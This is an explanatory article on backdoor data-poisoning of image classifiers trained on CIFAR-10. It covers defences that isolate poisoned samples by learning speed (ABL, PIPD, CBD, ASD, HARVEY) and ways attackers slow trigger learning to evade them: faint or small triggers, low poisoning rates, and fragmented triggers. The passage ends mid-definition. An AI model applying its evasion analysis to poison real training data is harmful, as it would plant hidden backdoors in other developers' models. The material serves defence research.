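# Backdoor attacks designed to erase the learning-speed gap

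## How defences use learning speed to find poisoned data

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means slipping altered samples into the training data. Developers often train on data they did not collect themselves, so they can build the backdoor into their own model without knowing it. Since 2021, a family of defences has looked for the altered samples by how quickly a model learns them, because models usually learn them sooner than the other samples. That gave attackers a reason to make their samples slower to learn. Most of the evidence on these attacks and defences comes from small image classifiers, especially those trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of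 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, stamps a small black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". This is roughly BadNets, a 2017 attack that most later papers use as their baseline. The 5,000 altered images are poisoned samples, which carry both the trigger (the checkerboard) and the attacker's target label ("airplane"). The other 45,000 are clean samples, so the poisoning rate is 10%. In a variant called a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already show airplanes, so every label stays correct.

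Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) writes ASR as Pr[f(B(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where f is the model, B(x) is the image with the trigger added, y is its true class and t is the target class. The condition y ≠ t excludes images from the target class, since the model would be right to assign them to that class anyway.

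*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), the paper that started this line of defence, gives figures for almost exactly this example. A small convolutional network trained on the poisoned set reached a clean accuracy of 85.43% and an ASR of 100%. The same network trained on untouched data reached a clean accuracy of 89.12%. A user who checked only accuracy would have seen a model a few points worse than hoped, with no sign of the cause. Many attacks also need less than 10% poison. Of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tried at lower rates, four came close to 100% ASR with 0.5%, or 250 images.

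How much an attacker can influence learning speed depends on what the attacker controls. A data-only attacker can change only the training data. The victim picks the network, loss function and schedule, and the attacker may know none of them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes this setting. Such an attacker can still privately train a surrogate for the victim's model and use it to design the poison. A training-control attacker, such as a contractor who trains a model for a client, also sets the loss function, the order of the data or the schedule.

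Some attacks can be carried out either with control of the training or with access to the data alone. The Dynamic attack, which uses a neural network to draw a different trigger on each image, originally involved control of the training. Li and colleagues used the finished trigger generator to poison a dataset in advance, so in their tests the attack needed only data access. This difference matters when interpreting results because the defences below assume that the defender runs the training. An attacker who chooses the loss function already controls part of that process, so beating a defence this way is less impressive than beating it with data alone.

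### Why a model learns the trigger first

Training lowers the loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sample's label. A ten-class model that is guessing gives each class a probability of about 10%, for a loss of about 2.3. The loss is near 0 when the model gives the sample's label a probability near 100%. To lower the loss on clean images, the network has to learn features that separate cats from dogs and trucks from cars across thousands of poses and backgrounds. On the poisoned images it needs only one feature, the checkerboard, which is the same every time and always comes with the label "airplane". The 5,000 samples therefore all push the network's weights towards the same simple rule.

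Li and colleagues measured the speed gap for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. The slower three were SIG, a clean-label attack that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and two attacks that work on the network's internal features, Feature Collision and the Latent Backdoor Attack. The gap also depends on the poisoning rate. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at 10% than at 5% or 1%. Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, measured training accuracy instead of loss and saw the same early lead for BadNets and SIG. They gave the same reason, that the model only has to map the trigger to the target.

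Zhu and colleagues tested the "simple rule" account more directly. They attached a two-layer side branch to a 16-layer network, running straight from the input to the final classifier, and trained both together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with equal weight on each branch's output. In the early epochs, the side branch had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the main network under all five attacks they plotted, so two layers were enough to learn the trigger but too few to classify photographs well. After one epoch of training under the BadNets attack, most poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the side branch's internal features, while in the main network they were scattered, often near images of their true class.

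All of these experiments train a network from random weights, which may matter. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) studied models built on encoders that someone else had already trained, and found no consistent evidence that backdoor features are easier to learn than clean ones. A pre-trained encoder already separates cats from dogs, which plausibly removes much of the head start that a checkerboard trigger has over the features of a cat. The speed gap occurs under common training conditions, and a defence that relies on the gap depends on those conditions too.

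### Anti-Backdoor Learning step by step

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples, sorts the samples by loss, and uses those it identifies as poisoned to remove the backdoor rather than only deleting them. Li and colleagues rejected the simpler defence of training for a few epochs and discarding the samples with the lowest loss. Although the loss on poisoned samples falls quickly on average, it stays high for some of them, and certain attacks still succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images left in the data. Training for longer before sorting does not help, because by about epoch 20 many clean images have a low loss too.

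The widening happens during the first 20 of 100 epochs. ABL replaces each sample's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with the threshold γ set at 0.5.

While a sample's loss is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training proceeds as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up, which Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% on the label, so when the model has begun to recognise an ordinary image, the probability it gives the label stays around that level. If the threshold γ were 0, the sign would always be positive and the method would reduce to normal training.

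The rule also applies to poisoned samples, but Li and colleagues say the loss on these samples falls so steeply that it escapes the threshold instead of hovering at 0.5 with the rest. The shape of cross-entropy probably helps. Training moves the model's score for a label in proportion to the total probability the model gives all other labels, which is 39% at a loss of 0.5 and 1% at a loss of 0.01. The rule therefore pushes the loss back up much more weakly when it has quickly dropped far below the threshold than when it approaches the threshold slowly. If this explanation is right, an attack would only need to make poisoned samples reach the threshold as slowly as clean ones do, without making the trigger hard to learn in any absolute sense.

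At epoch 20, ABL ranks the training set by loss and sets aside the lowest 1%, a step called loss isolation. On CIFAR-10 this is 500 images, so if 5,000 images are poisoned, the step leaves at least 4,500 of them behind by design. ABL then trains normally for 60 epochs on the full dataset, including the poisoned images, to recover clean accuracy.

Unlearning takes up the last 20 epochs. ABL now minimises the average loss on the bulk of the data minus the average loss on the isolated 500, so it keeps fitting the bulk while driving up the loss on the 500. If those 500 are poisoned, the easiest way to raise their loss is to stop associating the checkerboard with "airplane". This also disables the backdoor for the other 4,500 poisoned examples, because the whole backdoor depends on that one association. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the 500 and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at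 100%, and every other removal method they tried at this isolation rate also failed.

Against BadNets, ABL cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 3.04%, and its clean accuracy of 86.11% was slightly higher than the undefended model's. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. When half the training set carried the BadNets trigger, ABL still reduced the ASR to 4.98% with the same 500 images, but three other attacks at that rate still succeeded on between 16% and 27% of triggered images.

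The defence depends on how much of the isolated set is poisoned. Li and colleagues measured isolation precision, the share of the isolated 1% that is poisoned, for BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, precision was 100% with local gradient ascent and 26%, or about 130 images out of 500, with ordinary training up to the same epoch. Picking at random would have given 10%. Without gradient ascent, precision was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 89% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With gradient ascent, both rose to 100%. Raising γ to 1.0 or 1.5 left precision at 100% on all three datasets.

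BadNets has one of the most conspicuous triggers, and its loss is near zero by the second epoch. Yet by epoch 20 of normal training, only 26% of the lowest-loss samples are poisoned. The natural speed gap is large but brief, and it has largely closed by the time ABL sorts the samples. ABL relies instead on a gap that its modified loss has kept open. Slow learning under ordinary training therefore doesn't show that an attack beats ABL, because gradient ascent may still separate its samples from the clean ones.

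Widening the gap seems to matter more than the exact method used to widen it. Li and colleagues also tried the flooding loss, |ℓ − b| + b, which others had proposed to reduce overfitting and which also reverses training when the loss falls below a set level b. It worked about as well against four attacks. Moving the isolation step to epoch 10, 30 or 40 made only a small difference. Isolating more than 1% of the training data catches more poisoned images but also puts more clean images through unlearning, which lowers accuracy. Rates under 5% worked reasonably well.

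### Later defences on the same assumption

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) group ABL with several of its successors because they all assume that a model fits poisoned samples before clean ones early in training. They consider this assumption typically valid for large triggers and high poisoning rates, and their own test of ABL supports this. After training for 10 epochs on a CIFAR-10 set with 5% poisoned images, they isolated 5% of the set and caught 95% of the images with a corner-patch trigger. The successors use the assumption in different places, and a trigger that the model learned more slowly would hurt each of them differently.

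*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) introduces Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data (PIPD), the defence most similar to ABL. PIPD uses ABL's gradient-ascent loss, treats the lowest-loss 1% of the training data as a poisoned sample and the highest-loss 20% as a clean sample, then looks for the network channels where the two differ most. It repeats this comparison eight times, adding to the clean sample as it goes but never revising the poisoned one. Chen and colleagues report that PIPD catches 99.95% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean ones. They designed it to tolerate some mistakes in the starting 1%, but if that 1% contained hardly any poison, the comparison would lack a usable poisoned sample.

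Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), by Zhang and colleagues, trains two models without isolating any samples. The first trains for about five epochs and is expected to learn the backdoor and little else. CBD then trains the second, penalising it for resembling the first and weighting each sample by ℓ₁/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the sample's losses under the first and second models. Poisoned samples that the first model has learned have an ℓ₁ near zero and so get almost no weight, but any it has not yet learned would get a substantial weight in the second model's training, like difficult clean images.

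Unlike the other defences, the adaptively splitting defence (ASD), from Gao, Bai and colleagues' *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, spends most of its run treating low loss as a sign that a sample is clean. It starts with a trusted pool of ten images per class and uses labels only for samples in the pool, so the model has little chance to connect trigger and target, and poisoned samples keep a high loss. Difficult clean images also have a high loss. To separate the two, in its final stage ASD copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on all the samples with their labels, and measures how much each sample's loss drops. The loss drops sharply for poisoned samples and barely moves for difficult clean ones, so ASD adds the samples with the smallest drop to the pool. Only this step relies on the model learning poisoned samples quickly. If the trigger took longer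 than one epoch to learn, ASD would add poisoned images to the pool and train on their labels.

Newer work still relies on models learning poisoned samples faster, but treats this as an imprecise signal. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) observe that after training, some clean samples have losses as low as the poisoned ones, so no fixed cut-off can separate them exactly. Their defence, HARVEY, starts with the lower-loss half of the training set and, over several rounds, trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. Each round separates the clean and poisoned samples further. In the worst case they tested, the ASR was below 2%. HARVEY still needs the initial half to contain a higher proportion of poison than the full training set, and Zhao and Wressnegger use the speed gap to justify this assumption. Other defences don't require poison to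 be learned faster. For example, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) compares each sample's whole loss curve with those of known clean samples.

### What an attack has to change

An attack can shrink the average speed gap and still fail against loss isolation. In ABL's own results, loss fell most slowly for SIG, Feature Collision and the Latent Backdoor Attack, yet ABL cut the ASR of all three to below 0.1%. The Blend and Dynamic attacks, whose loss was near zero within two epochs, kept ASRs of 16.23% and 18.46%. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend was harder to defend against because it mixes the trigger into the whole picture, where it resembles patterns that occur in clean images.

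The average loss gap between poisoned and clean images is misleading because ABL doesn't use it. ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. If an attack raises the loss of 4,500 poisoned images until they are indistinguishable from clean ones but leaves the other 500 near zero, the average gap shrinks by nine tenths. The isolated set still consists of 500 poisoned images, as many as unlearning would have had if the attack had not raised any losses.

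The loss AUC (area under the curve) is a better summary than the average. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. For example, if two poisoned samples have losses of 0.1 and 0.6 and three clean ones have losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the poisoned sample has the lower loss in four of the six pairs, so the loss AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means that every poisoned sample has a lower loss than every clean one, and a value of 0.5 means that ranking by loss does not separate the two groups. Below 0.5, the model learns the poisoned samples more slowly than the clean ones, and the isolated set will tend to contain a smaller proportion of poison than the full dataset.

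When the losses of poisoned and clean images are thoroughly mixed, giving a loss AUC of 0.5, choosing the 500 images with the lowest loss is equivalent to choosing 500 at random. One image in ten is poisoned, so about 50 of the 500 will be, give or take a dozen or so. Unlearning then mostly raises the loss on the roughly 450 clean images. This is the baseline for judging any isolation precision figure, and it depends on the poisoning rate. At 1% poison, chance gives 5 poisoned images in 500. The maximum precision also depends on the number of poisoned images. If an attacker inserts only 250, the precision of a 500-image set can't exceed 50%.

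Loss AUC also has a limitation, because it weighs the whole ranking equally while ABL acts on only one end. The cases below are constructed examples, each with 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images.

| Order of the samples, lowest loss first | Loss AUC | Poisoned images in the lowest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All the poisoned images, then all the clean ones | 1.00 | 500 |
| 500 clean images, then all the poisoned ones, then the remaining clean ones | 0.99 | 0 |
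| 500 poisoned images, then everything else at random | 0.55 | 500 |
| Everything at random | 0.50 | about 50 |

In the second row, loss separates poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, yet ABL catches no poisoned images because a few very easy clean ones fill the isolated set. That attack would be fragile, because a defender who isolated 5% of the data instead of 1% would get 2,000 poisoned images in a set of 2,500. In the third row, the attack looks close to success by AUC, but every image ABL isolates is poisoned. Showing that an attack evades loss isolation therefore requires reporting both the loss AUC and the precision of the isolated set, measured under the defence's own modified loss. It also requires reporting the ASR after the defence has finished, since a trigger that the model never learns would easily pass the other two tests.

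In an appendix, Li and colleagues acknowledged that an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, could get around the threshold by forcing high loss values on the poisoned samples. They added that, as of 2021, it was not clear from the literature how to design such an attack without manipulating the training procedure, and they left the question for future work.

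## Weaker triggers and fewer poisoned samples

A data-only attacker can slow the learning of a trigger by making it fainter or smaller, or by poisoning fewer images. This doesn't require a new kind of attack, since every attacker already has to choose the trigger's strength and size and the number of poisoned images. Several studies found that these changes slow learning, but their results differ on how far an attacker has to go before ABL fails.

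### How opacity, size and poisoning rate enter the gradient

The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier that scores each class by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the trigger shifts k pixels, each by an amount a. Here a stands for opacity, so it is 1 for a solid checkerboard and 0.1 for one that is barely visible. A share α of the training set carries the trigger and the label "airplane", and p is the average probability that the model currently gives to "airplane" on those images. With cross-entropy loss, the poisoned images move the "airplane" weight on each trigger pixel by an amount proportional to α · a · (1 − p) in one training step. When the model next sees the trigger, each of the k pixels multiplies its new weight by a again. The step has therefore raised the trigger's contribution to the "airplane" score in proportion to

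α · k · a² · (1 − p).

A fainter trigger changes the weights less during training and also gets a smaller response from the weights already learned, so the push towards learning it falls with the square of its opacity. Cutting opacity from 100% to 20% divides that push by 25. The push is also proportional to the number of pixels in the trigger, so halving the side of a square patch reduces it to a quarter. It is proportional to the poisoning rate too, so going from 10% to 1% reduces it to a tenth. None of these changes has much effect on the gradient from the clean images, so the model learns classes such as cats and trucks about as fast as before but no longer learns the trigger faster than those classes.

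Relabelled images also create a conflict that only matters when the trigger is weak. As the model gets better at recognising cats, it gives a lower probability to "airplane" on a poisoned cat image with that label, and the trigger has to outweigh this. The model learns a strong trigger before it learns much about cats. If the trigger is weak, the loss on poisoned samples can rise for a while as the loss on clean samples falls. Clean-label attacks avoid the conflict because the image matches its label, so the loss can fall even if the model doesn't use the trigger.

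The exact powers in the formula don't carry over to deep networks, which are not linear and can amplify a faint pattern that recurs often enough. Measurements of their gradients do support the general account. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded gradients while an 18-layer network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Poisoned samples produced larger gradients than clean ones, and for a long period those gradients also agreed more from sample to sample (a higher signal-to-noise ratio). Once the network had learned a poisoned sample, it rarely forgot it.

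The trigger's opacity can differ between training and the attack. Wu and colleagues trained models on triggers blended into the image at strengths from 1% to 40%, then tested them at other strengths in that range. Stronger triggers at test time tended to give a higher ASR. An attacker could therefore train with a faint trigger and attack with a stronger one, provided the model had learned the faint one at all.

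### The backdoor learning slope

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, proposed a way to measure how readily a model takes up a backdoor. They give the poisoned samples an adjustable weight β, between 0 and 1, and find the model parameters w that minimise

L(clean data, w) + β · L(poisoned data, w) + λ · Ω(w),

where L is the loss and Ω is a regularisation term that penalises complex models, with strength λ. At β = 0 the model ignores the poison, and at β = 1 it treats a poisoned sample like any other. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, with the attacker's label as the right answer, against β. The backdoor learning slope is the steepness of that curve at its start, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

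θ = −(2/π) · arctan(∂L/∂β at β = 0).

A slope near 0 means that a little poison barely changes the loss on triggered test images, while a slope near 1 means that this loss drops sharply as soon as the poison has any weight.

The derivative in the formula is minus the product of three terms: the gradient of the loss on triggered test images, the inverse of the curvature of the training loss, and the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training samples. The linear example above is about the last term. The curvature term explains why the model matters as well as the data. Stronger regularisation increases the curvature, so the same gradient from the poisoned samples moves the parameters less.

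Most of the experiments used simple classifiers, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, on two-class problems with 1,500 training images each. Cinà and colleagues tested poison shares of 1%, 10% and 20%, and enlarged the sides of the trigger patch from 3 to 6 pixels on handwritten digits and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10. On larger photographs, they used a pattern covering the whole image and raised its intensity limit from 10, which is almost imperceptible, to 75. More poison, larger patches and more visible patterns all made the curve fall faster. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor quickly even with a low share of poison, while heavily regularised ones generally learned it slowly. With some regularisation settings, a classifier stayed accurate on clean images and the trigger had little effect, but fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was stronger.

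The slope is much less informative for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained residual networks on ten classes of photographs. Because the exact derivative is unstable for such models, they estimated it from the change in loss between β = 0 and a small positive β. For the 18-layer network after 10 epochs, with β = 0.01, the slope was 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poison. Yet the network misclassified 42% of triggered test images as the attacker intended at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. This is partly because the arctangent maps all large values to nearly the same number. A derivative of −140 gives a slope of 0.995, and a derivative of −1,400 gives 0.9995.

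The slope differs slightly from the speed gap because it compares fully trained models that give the poison different weights, while loss isolation compares poisoned and clean samples within one training run. A large gradient from the poisoned samples should increase both the slope and the speed gap, but the link between the slope and the losses ABL compares at epoch 20 is an inference.

### Loss curves for weaker attacks

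Loss curves from ordinary training are more direct evidence. Li and colleagues had already found that the loss on BadNets samples fell faster at higher poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues did the same for several attacks, varying both trigger strength and poisoning rate. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and it fell faster still with a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger.

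Wu and colleagues found an exception in some of their BadNets runs. The training loss on poisoned samples was no lower than on clean samples, although the finished model gave triggered test images the attacker's label far more reliably than it classified clean ones correctly. They suspect that the patch was so small that random cropping, a routine way of varying the training images, sometimes cut it off. An image cropped this way would still be labeled "airplane" but would lack the trigger, so its loss would stay high. If they are right, the victim's routine training can cause loss isolation to miss samples with a small patch, without any effort from the attacker.

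Properties other than opacity, size and poisoning rate also affect learning speed. Feature Collision and the Latent Backdoor Attack were among the slower attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison. Feature Collision alters an image so that a network represents it much like an image of another class, and the Latent Backdoor Attack ties its trigger to the internal features of the target class. A network trained from random weights doesn't have those features at first, which may be why it takes longer to learn the association.

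Li and colleagues concluded from their curves that the stronger the attack, the faster the loss on its poisoned samples falls. Feature Collision fits this rule, with a slow fall in loss and the lowest undefended ASR (88.52%) of the nine attacks they plotted. The Latent Backdoor Attack and SIG fit it badly, since both were slower than most but reached 99.13% and 99.46%. At least at a 10% poisoning rate, a trigger can be learned more slowly and still work almost every time. ABL stopped all three attacks, however, so they were not slow enough to evade it.

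### Detection at 5% and 0.3% poison

Guo and colleagues tested whether a lower poisoning rate can hide an attack from existing defences. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and ran eight defences, including ABL, PIPD and ASD, against three attacks. The first stamps a 6 × 6 patch on relabelled images. The second is a clean-label attack that spreads its trigger across the whole image by hiding it in the frequency components. The third adds cover samples, which carry the trigger with their correct label, and it defeated ABL at every rate tested. The attacker knew nothing about the victim's network or training settings. The researchers ran each attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3% (2,500 and 150 images) with the same trigger, so any difference in results between the two rates comes from the rate.

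After 10 epochs, the loss AUC for the patch and frequency triggers was above 0.5 at both poisoning rates but lower at 0.3%, so the learning-speed gap had narrowed but not closed. Detection fell much more than the drop in AUC would suggest. The table gives the share of poisoned images each defence caught.

| Defence | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Frequency, 5% | Frequency, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
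| ABL | 95% | 2% | 93% | 1% |
| PIPD | 95% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| ASD | 100% | 12% | 91% | 62% |

ABL isolated 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. At the lower poisoning rate, it caught 2% of the 150 patched images, or 3, so the other 2,497 isolated images were clean. For the frequency trigger, it caught 1 or 2. Picking 2,500 images at random would have caught 7 or 8. The shortfall is small enough that it could be partly luck, but ABL did no better than chance, even though the loss AUC was above 0.5. This is probably because CIFAR-10 contains thousands of very easy clean images, whose losses were even lower than those of the poisoned images.

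At the 0.3% poisoning rate, ABL's set of 2,500 images included only 3 of the 150 patched images among the 50,000. The losses of the patched images must have been higher relative to those of clean images than at the 5% rate, which is what slower learning would produce. Rarity by itself does not lower the share of poisoned images caught. At the 5% rate, ABL caught 95% of the patched images while flagging about 1% of the clean ones, so nearly all the poisoned images it caught had lower losses than about 99% of clean images. If that had still been true at 0.3%, only about 500 clean images would have had losses as low as those of about 142 of the patched images, and a set of 2,500 would easily have included those 142. Rarity does limit precision, because even a set of 2,500 containing all 150 patched images would have been only 6% poison, and unlearning would have fallen mostly on clean images.

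The 150 patched images were not too few for other methods in the comparison to find. One defence, which looks for samples whose internal features change when the image is transformed, caught all of them but wrongly flagged 7% of the clean images.

PIPD and ASD failed in ways one would expect from their designs. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, PIPD, which starts from the lowest-loss 1% of the data, flagged about 2% of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones. ASD divides the training set roughly in half, so a random split would have put 50% of the patched images on the suspect side, but ASD put only 12% there. The other 132 or so went into its trusted pool, probably because one epoch was too short for the copied model to learn such a rare trigger. Against the frequency trigger, ASD caught 62% of the poisoned images, slightly more than a random split would have.

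### Why ABL succeeded at 1%

Li and colleagues had also tested ABL at a low poisoning rate, with the opposite result. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and isolated 1%. ABL reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.52% to 3.01%, that of Blend to 8.58% and that of Dynamic to 13.36%. These figures are lower than those at 10% poison, slightly for BadNets and by several points for Blend and Dynamic. Li and colleagues expected this. A lower poisoning rate leaves fewer poisoned images in the data after isolation, which could compensate for a smaller speed gap.

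Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Li and colleagues reported the ASR of the finished model at 1% poison but not how many of the 500 isolated images were poisoned. ABL could have missed many poisoned images and still removed the backdoor. The poisoning rates also differ, and 500 poisoned images push a network to learn the trigger more than three times as strongly as 150 do. Both sets of results are consistent with a threshold between 0.3% and 1%. The studies also used different networks, and Guo and colleagues sorted the samples after 10 epochs instead of 20.

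More seriously, the two studies may have run different versions of ABL. Guo and colleagues list their settings for ABL without mentioning gradient ascent, which the method depends on, but they say they followed Li and colleagues' public code. If they left out gradient ascent, their result at 0.3% shows that plain loss ranking failed and is weak evidence about ABL.

Guo and colleagues' result at a 5% poisoning rate suggests that they used gradient ascent. Without it, Li and colleagues' isolated set was only 26% poison, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. Guo and colleagues caught 95% of the patched images at 5%, in an isolated set the same size as the poison. This evidence is indirect, because Guo and colleagues sorted at epoch 10, when the natural speed gap had probably closed less than it would have by epoch 20. Comparing runs at 0.3% with and without gradient ascent would settle the matter.

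Wu and colleagues report another case in which ABL failed at a lower poisoning rate, this time with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although 500 images chosen at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. The ABL code in BackdoorBench has two forms of gradient ascent, Li and colleagues' own and the flooding loss, so Wu and colleagues probably used one of them.

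Such an abrupt change probably depends on the attack as well as the rate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. If the rate is a share of the whole training set, as is usual, a clean-label attack at 10% puts the trigger on every image in the target class, and the model can recognise the class by the trigger alone. At 5%, half the class has no trigger, so the model also has to learn what those images look like. This attack also adds noise that makes the original content of the poisoned images harder to recognise. Until the model has learned the trigger, they should be harder to classify than ordinary images of the class, which would explain why ABL caught fewer of them than it would have by chance.

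Li and colleagues tested the same clean-label attack at 1% and reported an ASR of 0% after ABL. The attack had succeeded on only 54.39% of triggered images before the defence, so this result does not show that the isolation step found the poison. The researchers also trained the undefended models without random cropping, flipping or masking, because these hinder backdoors, whereas ABL used all three for 60 of its 100 epochs. A backdoor that worked about half the time might not have survived this even if ABL had isolated no poisoned images. This explanation is less convincing for BadNets, which had an ASR of 99.52% without the defence, so ABL probably succeeded against that attack at 1% because isolation worked. For a small patch on relabelled images, the best estimate is that 500 poisoned samples were still enough for ABL to find the backdoor and 150 were not.

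## Partial and randomised triggers

A model learns a fainter trigger more slowly, but the resulting backdoor can also be weaker. Some attacks avoid this tradeoff by putting only a fragment or a faint version of the trigger on each poisoned training sample, then using the complete, stronger trigger in the attack. Others give each poisoned image a different trigger, so no single pattern recurs. Both methods reduce the model's exposure to any one easy feature during training, which should narrow the speed gap, though very few experiments have tested this.

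The standard examples of fragmented triggers are Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Many defences train a model on the suspect data and then examine its internal features, the numbers it computes for each image just before the final classification. In these features, poisoned images usually form a cluster separate from the genuine images of the target class, and the defence deletes that cluster. Qi and colleagues designed both attacks to merge the two clusters by changing only the training data, not to affect learning speed. Both attacks also include cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. These discourage the model from relying on the trigger, so it is hard to tell what the fragments contribute.

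### How Adaptive-Blend divides its trigger

Adaptive-Blend modifies the older Blend attack, which mixes a fixed picture T (Hello Kitty, in this case) into a photograph x at opacity a:

x̃ = (1 − a) · x + a · T.

Qi and colleagues cut the picture into a 4 × 4 grid, so each of the 16 pieces covers 8 × 8 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. For every image they alter, they blend in a random half of the pieces at 15% opacity. They give 150 of these images the target label and keep the correct label on another 150, which serve as cover samples. The poisoning rate is 0.3% and the full poison budget is 0.6% of the training set. At test time, the attacker blends in all 16 pieces at 20% opacity.

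There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 pieces from 16, so few if any of the 150 poisoned images contain the same 8. But any two share four pieces on average, and this overlap lets the model learn the whole trigger even though no poisoned image contains all of it.

In a linear classifier, one training step moves each piece's weights by an amount proportional to 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, because each piece appears on half of the poisoned images at an opacity of 0.15. A poisoned training image contains 8 pieces at 0.15, so the step raises its score for the target class by 8 × 0.15 × 0.075 = 0.09 on the same scale. If every poisoned image had carried the full trigger at 0.2, the increase would have been 16 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. Fragmenting and fading the trigger together therefore cut the increase to about a seventh, the same as cutting the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.7%. The test input contains all 16 pieces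 at 0.2, so its score rises by 16 × 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.24, or 2.7 times as much as a training image's.

This difference between training and test inputs matters for loss isolation because the defence measures loss only on the training samples. Suppose a model with two classes, "cat" and "airplane", scores "cat" 2 points higher on a clean cat photograph, and that at this stage of training a trigger fragment adds 1.5 points to "airplane". The model still classifies the poisoned training image as a cat, and its loss on the label "airplane" is 0.97, well above ABL's threshold of 0.5. The full trigger adds 4 points, which puts "airplane" ahead by 2 and gives it a probability of 88%. The backdoor would already work while the poisoned samples still had high losses, like ordinary images the model had not yet learned.

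Deep networks may not add up fragments this neatly, but Qi and colleagues' results on a 20-layer network suggest that they come close enough. With fragments and no cover samples, the ASR was 89.0%, the same as for the plain Blend attack with 150 poisoned images. Adding cover samples lowered it to 76.5%. When Qi and colleagues kept the cover samples but used the standard full trigger for both training and testing, the ASR fell to 52.1%. The stronger test trigger thus recovered much of the ASR lost to the cover samples.

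### Adaptive-Patch and the strength of the test trigger

Adaptive-Patch uses four different small patches instead of pieces of one picture. Each altered training image receives one patch at random, and the patches' opacities are 50%, 20%, 50% and 30%. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned samples and 300 cover samples, a poison budget of 0.9%, so each patch appeared in only about 38 poisoned images. At test time, they applied two of the four patches at once, both fully opaque, and the ASR was 97.5%.

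In the linear picture, the effects of variety and low opacity multiply. A patch that appears on a quarter of the 150 images at 50% opacity gets a sixteenth of the push that a single opaque patch on all of them would get. At 20% opacity, it gets a hundredth. When a test input shows both of the 50% patches at full opacity, their combined contribution is four times what either one contributed to a training image.

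Qi and colleagues also varied the test trigger without changing the training recipe. When they showed the same two patches at 50% and 70% opacity, the ASR dropped from 97.5% to 59.7%. The patch that was faintest in training worked on only 25.6% of images when used alone. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from using a strong trigger at test time, but this also made the attack easier for STRIP to detect. STRIP, a defence that screens inputs while the model is in use, flagged 99.0% of the inputs with the strongest trigger and 35.0% of those with the two fainter patches.

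Faint patches also did not transfer to larger photographs. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Qi and colleagues made the training patches fully opaque and raised the poisoning rate to 1%, with another 2% of cover samples, to reach an ASR of 85.7%. An attacker who has to use opaque patches can still vary them, but loses the slower learning that comes from low opacity.

### The formal definition of slow release

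Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, a paper on detecting attacks of this kind, call training on partial triggers "slow release". Their definition describes the trigger by a pattern δ and a setting β, which can control its opacity or its geometry, such as size, spacing or location. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

A(x, β) = x ⊕ I(δ, β),

where I draws the pattern with the chosen setting and ⊕ combines it with the image. If R is the set of all possible settings, the attacker trains only on settings from a smaller set Rₜ. With D as the original data and c as the target class, the poisoned samples are

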